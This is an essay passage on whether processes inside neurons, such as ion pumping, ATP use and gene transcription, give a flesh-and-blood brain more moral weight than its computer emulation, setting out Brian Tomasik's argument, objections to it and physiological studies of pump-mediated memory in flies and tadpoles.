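# Do Processes Inside Neurons Add Moral Weight to a Brain?

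## What lies below the neuron, and what moral weight means

Brain cells do much more than signal to one another. They pump charged atoms across their membranes, burn fuel, and use their genes to replace worn-out parts. Proposals for copying a brain into a computer focus on the signalling and leave out much of the rest. The moral question is whether the copy would therefore lack anything of value.

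Suppose a woman touches a hot pan, snatches her hand back, swears and complains that it hurts. Engineers have built a computer model of her brain, connected it to a simulated body and fed it the same inputs. The simulated hand jerks back, and the model says the same words. Both rate the pain seven out of ten. But each neuron in the model only receives signals, combines them and sometimes sends one on. Nothing in the model corresponds to a real neuron's pumps, fuel or genes. If the woman's pain matters, does the model's matter too, and does it matter as much? Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, suggests on his website Reducing Suffering that the activity inside neurons may carry some moral weight, in which case the model could count for less than she does.

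### One signal through one cell

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Most neurons have a cell body, a tree of short branches (dendrites) where signals arrive, and one long fibre (the axon) along which a signal leaves. A thin fatty membrane encloses the cell. The fluid inside has more potassium and less sodium than the fluid outside, both in the form of electrically charged atoms (ions). At rest, the membrane lets potassium leak out more readily than it lets sodium in, so the inside sits at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside.

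Many neurons in the woman's brain respond to the burn. One of them has a dendrite very close to the end of another neuron's axon. This junction, including the gap, is called a synapse. When a signal reaches the end of the axon, the sending cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which drifts across the gap and binds to proteins in the receiving cell's membrane. Some of these proteins are ion channels, pores that open and let particular ions through. Sodium ions flow into the receiving cell, and the voltage across its membrane rises slightly.

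One such nudge rarely raises the voltage to the threshold of around −55 millivolts, but enough of them arriving close together will. At that threshold, a different set of sodium channels opens in response to the voltage itself. More sodium enters, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. Within about a millisecond, the inside of the cell swings from negative to positive. This swing is called a spike, or action potential. It travels down the axon because each stretch of membrane that spikes pushes the next stretch over its threshold. At the far end, it triggers the release of neurotransmitter onto the next cell.

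After a spike, the neuron has to get ready to fire again, a step that a description of it as a signalling unit can leave out. The voltage comes down as the sodium channels shut and potassium flows out through its own channels, and after a few milliseconds the inside of the cell is negative again. None of this uses fuel directly, because the ions move from where they are plentiful to where they are scarce. But each spike leaves a little more sodium and a little less potassium inside the cell.

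Ion pumps reverse that drift. They are membrane proteins that use energy to move ions against the direction in which they would otherwise flow. The main one pushes three sodium ions out of the cell and brings two potassium ions in for every molecule of ATP it uses. Cells break down ATP to power pumps and most other work, and a neuron has to keep making more of it, chiefly from glucose and oxygen. A single spike usually moves so few ions that the neuron could fire many more times before it needed the pumps, so they work to offset a gradual loss rather than to recharge the neuron after each spike.

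Other upkeep is slower. Cells clear used neurotransmitter out of the gap between neurons and pack a fresh supply for release. Channels, pumps and receptors wear out over hours or days, and the neuron replaces them by making new proteins. The first step is gene transcription, the copying of a stretch of DNA into RNA. Pumping, ATP use and transcription are all sub-neuronal processes, meaning physical or chemical activity inside a neuron or across its membrane, at a finer scale than the neuron's signals to other cells. Strictly, the opening of a channel is also a sub-neuronal process, although some computer models do include it.

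### What an emulation copies

An emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour and mental functions. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) follows Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A *simulation* produces the same outputs as the original from the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An *emulation* must also implement the same internal causal dynamics and produce its outputs through them, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

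Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation of the diarist would draw on the memory trace, or report that there was none. The model of the woman with the burnt hand is supposed to be an emulation in this sense. It swears because units corresponding to her neurons pass signals in the same pattern as her neurons do.

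The phrase "at a chosen level" carries a lot in this definition. A brain has structure all the way down to its atoms, nobody can measure all of it, and no computer could track it all. Someone therefore has to choose the level of detail, the finest scale that the emulation represents explicitly, and put simple rules in place of everything below. A common choice is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which reduces the whole neuron to a single voltage $V$:

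$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $I(t)$ is the current arriving from the synapses, $R$ is the resistance of the membrane, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to its resting value $V_{\text{rest}}$. Whenever $V$ reaches the threshold, the program records a spike, passes it to the connected units and resets $V$ to a fixed value. This reset takes one instruction that overwrites a number, whereas the woman's neuron needs channels, pumps, ATP and eventually new proteins to become ready to fire again.

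Some finer models divide each neuron into compartments with separate voltages, and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe the opening and closing of ion channels. Even these equations, in their usual form, treat ion concentrations as constants, so ion pumps have no role in them. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models along seven dimensions, including wiring, cell types, plasticity and temporal resolution, but neither energy use nor gene transcription is a separate dimension.

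No one knows how detailed a model must be to work. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether a faithful emulation can stop at neurons or must include individual molecules and their shapes, and they treat this as a question for experiment. Experiments are still far from the scale of a whole human brain. As of September 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about a cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. The case therefore simply assumes that the woman's emulation works. A model built from such simple units might never match her, and then the case would need a finer-grained one. The moral question would remain as long as the finer model still left something out.

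### Mattering, and mattering more

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of a fingernail, which has no moral status, so nobody has to justify cutting it up and throwing it away. Destroying a being with even very low status requires some justification, and the reasons against destroying it must concern the being itself. If the only objection to smashing the emulation's computer were that its owner would be upset, the emulation would have no more moral status than a vase.

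Moral weight is how much a being or its experience counts compared with others that also matter. Some philosophers think moral status also comes in degrees, with a strong presumption against killing a human adult, a weaker one for a dog and a very weak one for a fish, which makes status similar to weight. The two are easier to work with if status means whether a being matters and weight means how much.

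Most of the careful work on moral weight concerns animals. In *New Open Access Book*, Bob Fischer describes a moral weight, very roughly, as the adjustment that makes the estimated impact of helping animals comparable with that of helping humans. *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*, from Rethink Priorities, the research organisation where Fischer did this work, illustrates the adjustment with invented numbers. It sets a healthy human life at 100 and supposes that a chicken's welfare can range only from −5 to 5. If a battery cage puts the bird at −2.5 and an aviary puts it at −1.25, moving it from the cage to the aviary gains 1.25 points, and a year of that improvement is worth 0.0125 of a healthy human year. A being's *welfare range* is the distance from its worst state to its best, and multiplying that range by its lifespan gives its *capacity for welfare*.

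Rethink Priorities can equate weight with capacity for welfare only because it assumes, among other things, that equal amounts of welfare count equally no matter whose they are. A chicken gets less weight because it can feel less pain, not because it is a chicken. "The emulation counts for less" could mean that the emulation's pain is fainter than the woman's, even though both rate their pain a seven. It could also mean that the two pains are equally bad for those who have them but that the emulation's should still count for less. Anyone who accepts the equal-welfare assumption must reject the second claim but could still accept the first.

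Intelligence is separate from both status and weight. If intelligence determined the strength of a being's claim, cleverer people would have a stronger right not to be killed than slower ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this fits badly with common moral belief. Tomasik gives a similar example of a depressed person who does not know which medicine would help her. A far superior mind might find the answer obvious, but her ignorance hardly makes her misery count for less. In the case of the burnt hand, the woman and her emulation would get the same score on any test, so a difference in weight between them would have to come from something other than intelligence.

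For many people that something is consciousness. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, and a conscious experience has valence if it feels pleasant or unpleasant. *Moral Status*, a text from Cambridge University Press, connects consciousness to moral status through interests, arguing that paintings and cars lack moral status because nothing can go well or badly *for* them. Pain is about the clearest example of something going badly for someone. Hedonists go further and hold that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience. Rejecting hedonism may change less than expected, since Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasures and pains make up a large part of welfare on other theories too, and that the choice of theory would probably change its comparisons between humans and animals by less than a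 factor of ten.

Kant grounded moral standing in autonomy, the capacity to set ends for oneself by practical reasoning, rather than in feeling. An emulation that reasons just as the woman does would seem to have that capacity whether or not it feels anything. But the case is about pain, and for pain it matters a good deal what sort of thing a mind is.

### Functionalism and biological naturalism

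Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by their causes, their effects and their relations to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire intervenes, wincing or moaning. Whatever plays this role is pain, much as anything that traps or kills mice is a mousetrap, a comparison used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008). The physical mechanism that carries out a function is its realiser, and one function can have several. The realiser of the woman's pain is living cells, and the realiser of the emulation's would be electronic circuits. Functionalism requires the right internal states and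 relations among them as well as the right behaviour, since a good actor can wince without being in pain and a determined patient can be in agony without wincing. Functionalists can disagree about how far inside one has to look, and whether that includes the inside of a single neuron.

Biological naturalism, a term the philosopher John Searle introduced, covers a family of views on which consciousness depends on biological features that ordinary computers lack. In its most discussed recent defence, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth questions whether computation is a sufficient basis for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. If that is right, the emulation may reproduce every word of the woman's complaint without feeling anything, and someone who ties moral status to feeling would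 then doubt whether it has any moral status, not just how much moral weight it has. Proponents disagree about which biological features matter. They also have to explain what makes a feature biological, and Johannes Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems.

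## The argument that a brain counts for more than its emulation

Tomasik largely sides with the functionalists, but he argues that even a functionalist can have a reason to give the woman more weight than the model of her brain. His argument does not rely on biological naturalism. He makes it in a few sentences of *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that is mostly about whether a human's suffering counts for more than an insect's. He presents it as the grain of truth in Searle's objection that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet.

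### The premises

Tomasik does not number his steps, but they come to this:

1. Other things equal, a brain with more complex functional behaviour has more moral weight.
2. The cells and molecules in a brain have functional behaviour of their own, below the level of signals between neurons.
3. That behaviour adds something to the brain's moral weight, however little.
4. An advanced civilisation could emulate the brain with less matter than the brain contains, and with less of this low-level activity.
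5. So, other things equal, the emulation would have less moral weight than the brain.

His examples of low-level behaviour are the movement of neurotransmitters, the use of ATP, ion pumping and gene transcription. Premise 2 is hard to dispute if "functional behaviour" just means having regular causes and effects, since an ion pump has those.

The argument needs premise 4 because computer hardware has low-level activity too. Tomasik grants that its moving electrons and switching transistors give an emulation some complex processing of its own. If all low-level activity counts, this processing might make up for the missing pumps. He therefore looks ahead to computers so efficient that they could run the woman's mind on less matter than her skull holds. But such a computer wouldn't necessarily do less, since a small, dense machine could have more activity than a large, slow one. The amount of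 matter is at best a rough guide to complexity.

The premises don't favour living tissue, either. If engineers ran the woman's emulation on a warehouse of inefficient computers whose low-level activity far exceeded that of her brain, the same reasoning would imply that the emulation counts for more than she does. Tomasik would probably not welcome this conclusion, because elsewhere in the essay he guesses that a Lego computer and a microscopic one matter about equally if they run the same algorithm.

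The premises also leave the size of the difference open. Take some invented numbers: the woman has a weight of 100, and her sub-neuronal processes supply 1 of it. If the emulation's hardware has a tenth as much low-level activity, the emulation gets 99.1. If those processes supply 50 of her 100, it gets 55. Both cases satisfy every premise. (The sums assume that contributions simply add up, which Tomasik does not claim.)

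He hedges the argument a good deal. He says that the brain is more complex than the emulation "in some sense", and that how much extra consideration it deserves for that is "up for debate". He notes that people who think of the mind as embodied may also want a detailed simulated body and surroundings before they count a simulation as much as a person. He thinks it plausible that both the brain and the emulation deserve significant weight. He concludes only that "it's not wrong to continue giving them unequal moral weight", and doesn't say that giving them equal weight is a mistake.

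### Why complexity, and why so far down

Premise 1 is based on the view that consciousness consists of many things. Tomasik gives a toy formula in which a mind's degree of consciousness is the sum of its learning ability, memory capacity, integration of information and so on. A more complex brain has larger terms and so a larger total.

Tomasik distrusts any single test of consciousness because trivial programs can pass it. In Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About*, he gives a few lines of code in which an object checks whether its mood variable reads "happy" or "sad" and picks "smile" or "cry" to match. If self-reflection were all that mattered, this object would matter, but hardly anyone would care about it. Tomasik attributes the difference to everything else that happens in a human who notices a mood, which he calls "bells and whistles", a phrase he borrows from Carl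 Shulman. Removing these additions one at a time reduces the value, but there seems to be no single step at which it vanishes.

Nearly everything on these lists is something a mind can do, which is a problem for the argument. Robert Wiblin's argument for giving bigger brains more weight, which Tomasik also cites, relies on abilities too. Wiblin compares a mouse with a Mouse+, which has the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery that lets it do everything the mouse can and more, and he argues that the extra abilities must count for something. If the woman's emulation works, it learns, remembers and reflects as well as she does. She has all its signalling plus pumps and genes, but unlike the extra machinery in Mouse+, these give her no cognitive ability that the emulation lacks. Someone could therefore accept Wiblin's argument about mice and still give the pumps no weight.

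Tomasik needs premise 3 to extend moral weight to ion pumps, and he has an argument that would establish it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), he tells Luke Muehlhauser that "conscious" is a fuzzy concept that things fit to different degrees. A human might fit it 99% and an electron 0.01%. He holds that nothing fits it at exactly zero, because everything lies at some finite distance from the centre of the concept. If moral weight follows degree of fit, everything has at least a little, including an ion pump.

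Muehlhauser objected that nobody uses concepts this way elsewhere. Someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to feel even slightly fond of sea slugs, although sea slugs must also be some finite distance from that concept. Tomasik answered that tiny degrees of fit matter when the number of things is enormous, as with the roughly $10^{80}$ electrons in the universe.

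Muehlhauser seems to have the stronger argument here. A finite distance guarantees a nonzero fit only if we have already chosen a measure of fit that never reaches zero. Let $d$ be a thing's distance from the centre of the concept. As $d$ grows, $1/d$ shrinks without ever reaching zero, whereas $\max(0,\, 1 - d/r)$ falls gradually and reaches zero at distance $r$. Both measures describe a concept that applies by degrees, and the lack of a sharp edge to consciousness doesn't favour either one. The large numbers don't help if each thing's fit is zero, because the total is then zero too. Even if the argument worked, it would give the transistors in the emulation's computer some weight on the same terms as the pumps, so it would favour the woman only if her brain had more such activity.

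### Consciousness as a label

Tomasik says only "not wrong" because he thinks there is no fact to be right about. In Reducing Suffering's *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness*, he calls consciousness "a definitional category into which we classify minds". He compares asking whether a digital mind is really conscious to asking whether a rock that people eat off is really a table. Someone who knows the rock's shape, its hardness and what people do with it has nothing left to discover about it and only has to decide whether to call it a table.

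Philosophers call this position type-A physicalism, and Tomasik defends it in a Reducing Suffering essay on the hard problem of consciousness. Type-A physicalists compare consciousness to life. Once biologists have explained how an organism grows, feeds and reproduces, they don't also have to explain why it is alive. Type-B physicalists agree that consciousness is physical, but they think of it as a definite property that researchers have to match with brain processes by looking for correlations. The type-A view does not imply that the woman feels no pain. Tomasik's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares consciousness to nations and tables, which are categories that people construct but that still track real differences in the world.

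This matters because an obvious reply to the argument about pumps is that the woman and her emulation feel the same pain, so nothing else about them could make one pain count for more. Tomasik answers that there is no separate realm of experience in which the two could match exactly, only two physical processes that share important algorithms but differ in many ways at lower levels. To call their pains "the same" is to judge that the similarities are what matters, and he thinks a person may judge otherwise. His Center on Long-Term Risk essay also gives a reason to look at the lower levels. The parts of a brain that produce speech and explicit thought have no access to most of what happens beneath them, so someone who studies the physical operations may come to value processes that had "suffered" in silence.

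A person who regards consciousness as a label may give gene transcription moral weight, but is equally free to give it none, as Tomasik himself once did. In his Reducing Suffering essay on computations, most of which he wrote in 2013, he proposed a Criterion of Subjective Indistinguishability, which says that two versions of your brain deserve equal weight if you could not tell from the inside which one you were. You cannot tell from the inside how thick your wires are or whether your neurons are silicon, so on this criterion neither matters. He lists RNA transcription, digestion and hormone release among the computations that go on outside awareness and so don't matter either, which means the woman and her emulation would deserve equal weight.

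In July 2016 he added a note calling the criterion "slightly inadequate". One problem was that it left unclear what counts as "telling". A Windows computer can correctly print that it is not running a Mac operating system, while a person with severe aphasia may be unable to say anything. Another was how much detail something needs to count as a version of your brain. He asks whether a simulation fails to count because it leaves out atomic-level quantum mechanics, and whether a tiny model of someone's general behaviour counts even if it has no neurons. These are good questions, but they only weaken a reason for ignoring transcription and don't give a reason to care about it.

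The label view has other defenders. *Consciousness Semanticism* (2022) develops a similar theory, and *No Ghost in the Machine* accepts that such a view casts doubt on whether we can ever find out which things are "truly" conscious, and to what degree. But David Chalmers, who introduced the type-A and type-B labels, thinks that most materialist philosophers are type B. David Pearce, quoted in *Consciousness Realism*, objects that an oasis in the desert may turn out to be a mirage, but the mirage itself is not an illusion. Likewise, if something merely seems to be agony, the seeming still needs to be explained. Tomasik replies that people's certainty on this point is probably a bug in how their minds work. In *My Confusions about the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2014), he admits that he still feels confused about consciousness at an emotional level, even though he thinks his view is probably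 right.

### If there is a fact about how it feels

A realist about consciousness thinks there is a fact about how the burn feels to the woman, and another about how it feels to the emulation, if it feels like anything. Suppose it feels exactly the same to both. If pain is bad because of how it feels, the pumps could matter only by changing the experience, so the two pains would seem to be equally bad.

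The phrase "would seem" leaves some room for doubt. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as open questions whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are, in a way that affects how bad they are, and how to weigh the number of subjects against the number of experiences. A realist could use either question to argue that the woman's brain contains more pain than the emulation, or more fully conscious pain. But the realist would then have to show that pumps or genes make that difference, which Tomasik does not try to do in his argument.

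The realist can also distinguish pain that is fainter from pain that is equally strong but counts for less. The philosopher David DeGrazia calls the first *unequal interests* and the second *unequal consideration*. If a realist grants that the woman and the emulation feel the same, only unequal consideration could give her pain more weight, and the equal-welfare assumption rules that out. Tomasik thinks the distinction isn't sharp, because he sees no measure of suffering that is independent of moral judgement. When he says that one being suffers more, he partly means that he cares more about what happens to it.

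### The principle of substrate non-discrimination

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have given a well-known statement of the opposing view. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, call it the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination. It applies to two beings if

- they have the same functionality,
- they have the same conscious experience, and
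- they differ only in their substrate, the material that implements them.

Two such beings have the same moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that moral status comes in degrees, so the principle applies to how much a being counts as well as whether it counts.

They defend it by analogy with racism, arguing that substrate lacks fundamental moral significance for the same reason that skin colour does. Bostrom (2001) had already objected to "carbon-chauvinism" on these grounds in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reach a similar position in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They assume that if two beings deserve different degrees of consideration, some relevant difference must explain it. They then propose that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant, so the underlying architecture matters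 only through its effects on those properties.

The principle does not imply that a computer could be conscious or function as a human does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that substrate can matter a great deal if it affects sentience or functionality. Someone who thinks the emulation feels nothing can accept the principle and still give the emulation no moral weight, because on that view the brain and the emulation do not have the same experience.

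Tomasik can accept the principle too, as long as he denies that the woman and her emulation have the same functionality, which the principle requires. He describes the flesh-and-blood brain as more complex "even from a functionalist standpoint", because he counts what cells and molecules do as part of what the brain does. By that standard, the two differ in functionality, so the principle does not apply to them.

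If functionality includes what happens at the scale of molecules, a brain and its emulation could never have the same functionality, because neurons and transistors never do all the same things at that scale. The principle would then never protect an emulation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky evidently mean functionality at a coarser scale. In their account of uploading, the scan has to capture neurons, their connections and any other features "functionally relevant to the original brain's operation". An ion pump would count only if leaving it out made the copy work differently.

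If functionality is understood in this coarser sense, a successful emulation meets the first condition. Tomasik would then have to reject the principle or deny that the woman and the emulation have the same experience. His view of consciousness lets him deny this, because on that view whether two experiences are the same is partly a decision about which similarities to care about. A realist who grants that the two have the same function and the same experience would have to reject the principle to hold that the brain counts for more.

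Tomasik would give a silicon brain the same weight as a carbon one if its low-level activity were equally rich, so the comparison with racism does not quite fit his view. Differences between human brains are a closer comparison. He points out that men's brains are slightly larger than women's on average, and asks whether people with intellectual disabilities would matter less if complexity counted. A defender of weighting by complexity can reply that treating all humans as equals is a wise policy whatever the underlying weights. Many people will think that equality among humans is more than a wise policy, which gives them some reason to be suspicious of premise 1.

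### Four ways the processes could matter

"Ion pumps add moral weight" could mean several things, and the emulation fares very differently under each of them.

| Reading | What the sub-neuronal processes do | What follows for the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | They make an experience count for more | Its pain counts for somewhat less than hers |
| Part of the mind | They belong to what her mind does | It has a different mind, whose pain might count for less, the same or more |
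| Condition | They make experience possible at all | It feels nothing |
| Separate bearers | They, or the cells they occur in, matter on their own account | Its pain counts in full, but it lacks the companions that she has in her cells |

Tomasik's wording fits the multiplier best, because he would give the extra consideration to the brain, for having more complex activity beneath its neurons' signalling, and not to the molecules themselves. His text is a little less definite than "multiplier", though, and he might mean that the processes add a fixed amount. The two readings differ when the woman is under general anaesthesia, since her neurons go on pumping ions and copying genes while she is unconscious. If these processes multiply the weight of her experience, they contribute nothing during the operation, because she has no experience. If they instead add weight of their own, they go on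 contributing while she feels nothing, and it becomes hard to say what is being weighed.

Tomasik offers some support for treating the processes as part of the mind, saying that the living brain is more *algorithmically* complex and that cells and molecules have functional behaviour. But a function in the brain need not belong to the mind, just as a functionalist does not count the heart's functions as part of being in pain. Tomasik never claims that pumping or transcription in neurons is among the causes and effects that make the woman's state a state of pain, and a functionalist would need that claim to count these processes as part of her mind.

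He cannot mean that the processes are required for consciousness, since he thinks it plausible that the emulation deserves significant weight. Others take that possibility seriously. In *New Paper in Draft*, Schwitzgebel posts the abstract of an article he wrote with Jeremy Pober. It cites Cao, Block and Seth as recent critics who stress that humanlike consciousness might require our particular biological substrate.

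The passage on emulation does not treat cells or molecules as separate bearers of weight either, but Tomasik is open to the idea elsewhere. Discussing a nation whose citizens together act as one brain, he sees no reason why several layers of a system could not all be conscious at once. In his conversation with Muehlhauser, electrons also have weight of their own, whether or not they belong to a brain. The best available defence of premise 3 therefore does not fit it well, because if everything has a little weight, the pump's weight is its own, and premise 3 requires that weight to count as the woman's.

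A realist will find the multiplier the hardest of these to accept, because it means two identical experiences can differ in moral weight. The others avoid this problem. If the processes are part of the mind, or are necessary for having any experiences, then the woman and the emulation probably do not feel the same thing. If the cells have moral weight of their own, her pain and the emulation's can count equally, with the cells counting in addition.

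The choice of reading would also affect whom to treat. Suppose a doctor can relieve either the woman's burn or the same burn in some number of emulations. If the processes are a multiplier, she comes before one emulation, but enough emulations would outweigh her. If they are a condition, no number of emulations would. If they are part of the mind, the doctor would have to know how the two kinds of mind differ before choosing. If her cells are separate bearers, they give the doctor a reason to treat her first only if the burn is bad for them too. A sodium-potassium pump that keeps working may be no worse off when she is in pain.

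## What ion pumps, gene transcription and other cell processes do in a brain

If Tomasik's second premise requires only regular causes and effects, it is true of every cell in the body and gives no more reason to count a neuron's pumps than a kidney's. But in at least some neurons, some internal processes perform some of the functions that people usually attribute to signals between neurons, which makes the premise more interesting.

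### Upkeep and signalling

We can learn whether a process matters to signalling by seeing how signalling changes when the process speeds up or slows down. Stopping the process is less informative, because almost anything would pass that test. A brain would soon stop signalling if all its ion pumps stopped, but it would also do so if the heart stopped, and the heart is no part of how neurons exchange signals.

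A process is *upkeep* if, for a given input from other cells, the cell's next signals are the same whatever state the process is in within its normal working range. It is *part of the signalling* if those signals change with its state, and its state depends in some regular way on what has been happening in the cell. This last condition excludes noise, such as the random jostling of molecules that shifts a spike by a fraction of a millisecond.

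Physiologists can sometimes test whether a process in a neuron is only upkeep or also part of how the neuron handles signals, by holding the process constant and seeing whether anything changes. An engineer could test a telephone exchange's power supply the same way, by holding the voltage constant. The supply is upkeep if calls go through identically at 225 volts and at 235. If the voltage sagged after every busy hour and the exchange then connected calls more slowly, the supply would be part of how the exchange handles calls.

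Two of Tomasik's four examples are fairly easy to classify as signalling or upkeep. The movement of neurotransmitter across a synapse is plainly part of the signalling, and even simple emulations include its effect. ATP use is mostly upkeep, because a neuron with plenty of ATP signals no differently when it has slightly more. One exception is that some neurons have potassium channels that open when ATP runs low, which makes those cells fire less. Ion pumping and gene transcription are harder to classify.

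### The pump cycle and what it costs

The sodium-potassium pump works by changing shape:

1. The pump is open to the inside of the cell, and three sodium ions bind to it.
2. An ATP molecule breaks down and leaves a phosphate group on the pump, which closes on the inside and opens on the outside.
3. In its new shape the pump holds sodium only weakly, so the three ions drift away. Two potassium ions bind in their place.
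4. The phosphate group comes off, the pump returns to its first shape, and the potassium ions enter the cell.

Each cycle of the pump moves three positive charges out of the cell and two in, for a net loss of one. The pump therefore produces a small electric current, which lowers the voltage across the membrane.

This pumping uses a lot of energy. In *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) used anatomy and physiology to estimate where the energy for signalling goes in rodent grey matter. They assumed that four times as much sodium enters during a spike as the minimum needed to change the voltage. That figure came from the squid giant axon, where sodium and potassium channels are open at the same time and their currents partly cancel. Later measurements showed much less overlap in mammals. In *Updated energy budgets for neural computation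 in the neocortex and cerebellum*, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) recalculated the budget with a factor of 1.24, and the estimated share of energy used for spikes fell by more than half.

| Use of signalling energy in the cerebral cortex | 2001 estimate | 2012 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Effects of neurotransmitter on the receiving cell | 34% | 50% |
| Holding the resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
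| Releasing and recycling neurotransmitter | 6% | 9% |

The energy in the first three rows goes mostly to pumping ions back to where they came from, and in the newer estimate these rows add up to 91%. But the table leaves out tasks unrelated to signalling, such as replacing worn-out molecules. Howarth and colleagues cite estimates that these tasks use from a quarter of total energy (in rodent cortex) to a half (in the whole brain). On those figures, the first three rows account for between 46% and 68% of the tissue's total energy use.

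Energy researchers classify ion pumping as "signalling" and reserve "housekeeping" for work such as molecular repair, whereas physiologists traditionally call the pump a housekeeper. These labels can mislead, since neither shows what the pump does by the test above. Energy used to clear up after signals may still be spent on upkeep.

*Quantitative imaging of energy expenditure in human brain* (2012) used a form of magnetic resonance imaging that tracks phosphorus, an element in ATP, to estimate that one cortical neuron in a resting person uses about 4.7 billion ATP molecules per second. If half of that powers pumps, the neuron expels about seven billion sodium ions every second. Energy use varies widely between types of neuron. Howarth and colleagues calculate that in the rat cerebellum, signalling alone uses about 8.2 billion ATP molecules per second in a Purkinje cell, which is a large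 neuron, and about 130 million in a tiny granule cell.

How much energy a cell process uses is a poor guide to its function, which counts against measuring moral weight in ATP. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) blocked non-signalling processes one at a time in slices of juvenile rat brain and measured the drop in oxygen use. Rebuilding actin filaments and microtubules, two kinds of protein fibre in the cell's internal scaffolding, accounted for 25% and 22% of oxygen use, and making fats for another 18%. Making proteins used little, although long-term memory depends on it.

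### How pumps can affect later signals

If a neuron fires intensely enough for sodium to build up inside it, its pumps speed up, and their extra current lowers the neuron's voltage below its usual resting level. The neuron is then harder to excite until the pumps have cleared the excess sodium. So a pump's activity could, in principle, depend on a cell's recent firing and affect how the cell responds next.

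Pulver and Griffith (2010), in *Spike integration and cellular memory in a rhythmic network*, showed that this happens in fruit fly larvae. They injected current into motor neurons, the cells that drive muscles, for five seconds to make them fire. When the current stopped, one neuron's voltage fell about 20 millivolts below rest and took 15 to 20 seconds to recover.

They then ruled out other causes. The dip depended on spikes, because tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks the sodium channels that produce spikes, removed it even though the injected current raised the voltage as much as before. The membrane's electrical resistance did not change during the dip, as it would have if many potassium channels had opened. Ouabain, a drug that blocks the pump, abolished the dip, and a defective pump gene greatly reduced it.

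The depth of the dip was proportional to the number of spikes, whether the neuron had fired steadily or in bursts, so Pulver and Griffith call it a spike counter. The dip also delayed the neuron's next spike, because the lower voltage made a normally inactive potassium channel available again. After twenty bursts at roughly the pace of crawling, the delay remained longer than normal for up to five seconds. Larvae with defective pumps in their motor neurons crawled more slowly, though this may be partly because the defect also made the neurons more excitable.

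A computer model by Megwa, Pascual and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal dynamics of Na/K pump mediated memory traces*, comes close to holding the voltage of the telephone exchange constant. They gave a simplified fly motor neuron a pump whose current depends on the sodium concentration inside the cell:

$$I_{\text{pump}} = \frac{I_{\max}}{1 + \exp\left(\dfrac{N_{1/2} - [\text{Na}^+]}{s}\right)}$$

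Here $I_{\max}$ is the largest current the pump can produce (75 picoamperes), $N_{1/2}$ is the sodium concentration at which it produces half that current (40 millimolar), and $s$ sets how sharply the current responds to changes in concentration (10 millimolar). At rest the sodium concentration is almost exactly 40 millimolar, so the pump current is about 37.5 picoamperes. If firing raised the concentration to 50 millimolar, the current would be about 55 picoamperes.

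One version of the model had a fixed sodium concentration, so the pump ran at a constant rate and only offset the leak of ions at rest. This neuron fired at a steady rate when given five seconds of steady input. When sodium could vary, the same input produced firing that slowed over time, followed by a dip lasting tens of seconds. Some of that difference might arise because sodium flows in less forcefully as it accumulates. To exclude that effect, a third version let the changing concentration affect only the pump, and some inputs still made the neuron stop firing before the five seconds were up.

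In the equation, pump current follows the sodium level instantly, but it changes slowly because sodium takes time to build up and clear. Strictly speaking, the trace of recent firing is the sodium, which affects the voltage through the pump.

### From tadpoles to the cortex

Similar effects occur in vertebrates. In *Bimodal modulation of short-term motor memory via dynamic sodium pumps*, Hachoumi, Rensner and colleagues (2022) found that the voltage of spinal neurons in frog tadpoles dips by up to about 10 millivolts for about a minute after intense swimming. If the tadpole swims again within that time, the new bout is shorter and weaker. Heitler, Hachoumi and colleagues (2025), at the same university, tested the idea with four model neurons in *Computer simulations of a dynamic sodium pump-mediated hyperpolarization and short-term motor memory*. Without pumps, the model produced swimming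 rhythms that never ended, but bouts ended by themselves once the researchers added pumps that responded to activity.

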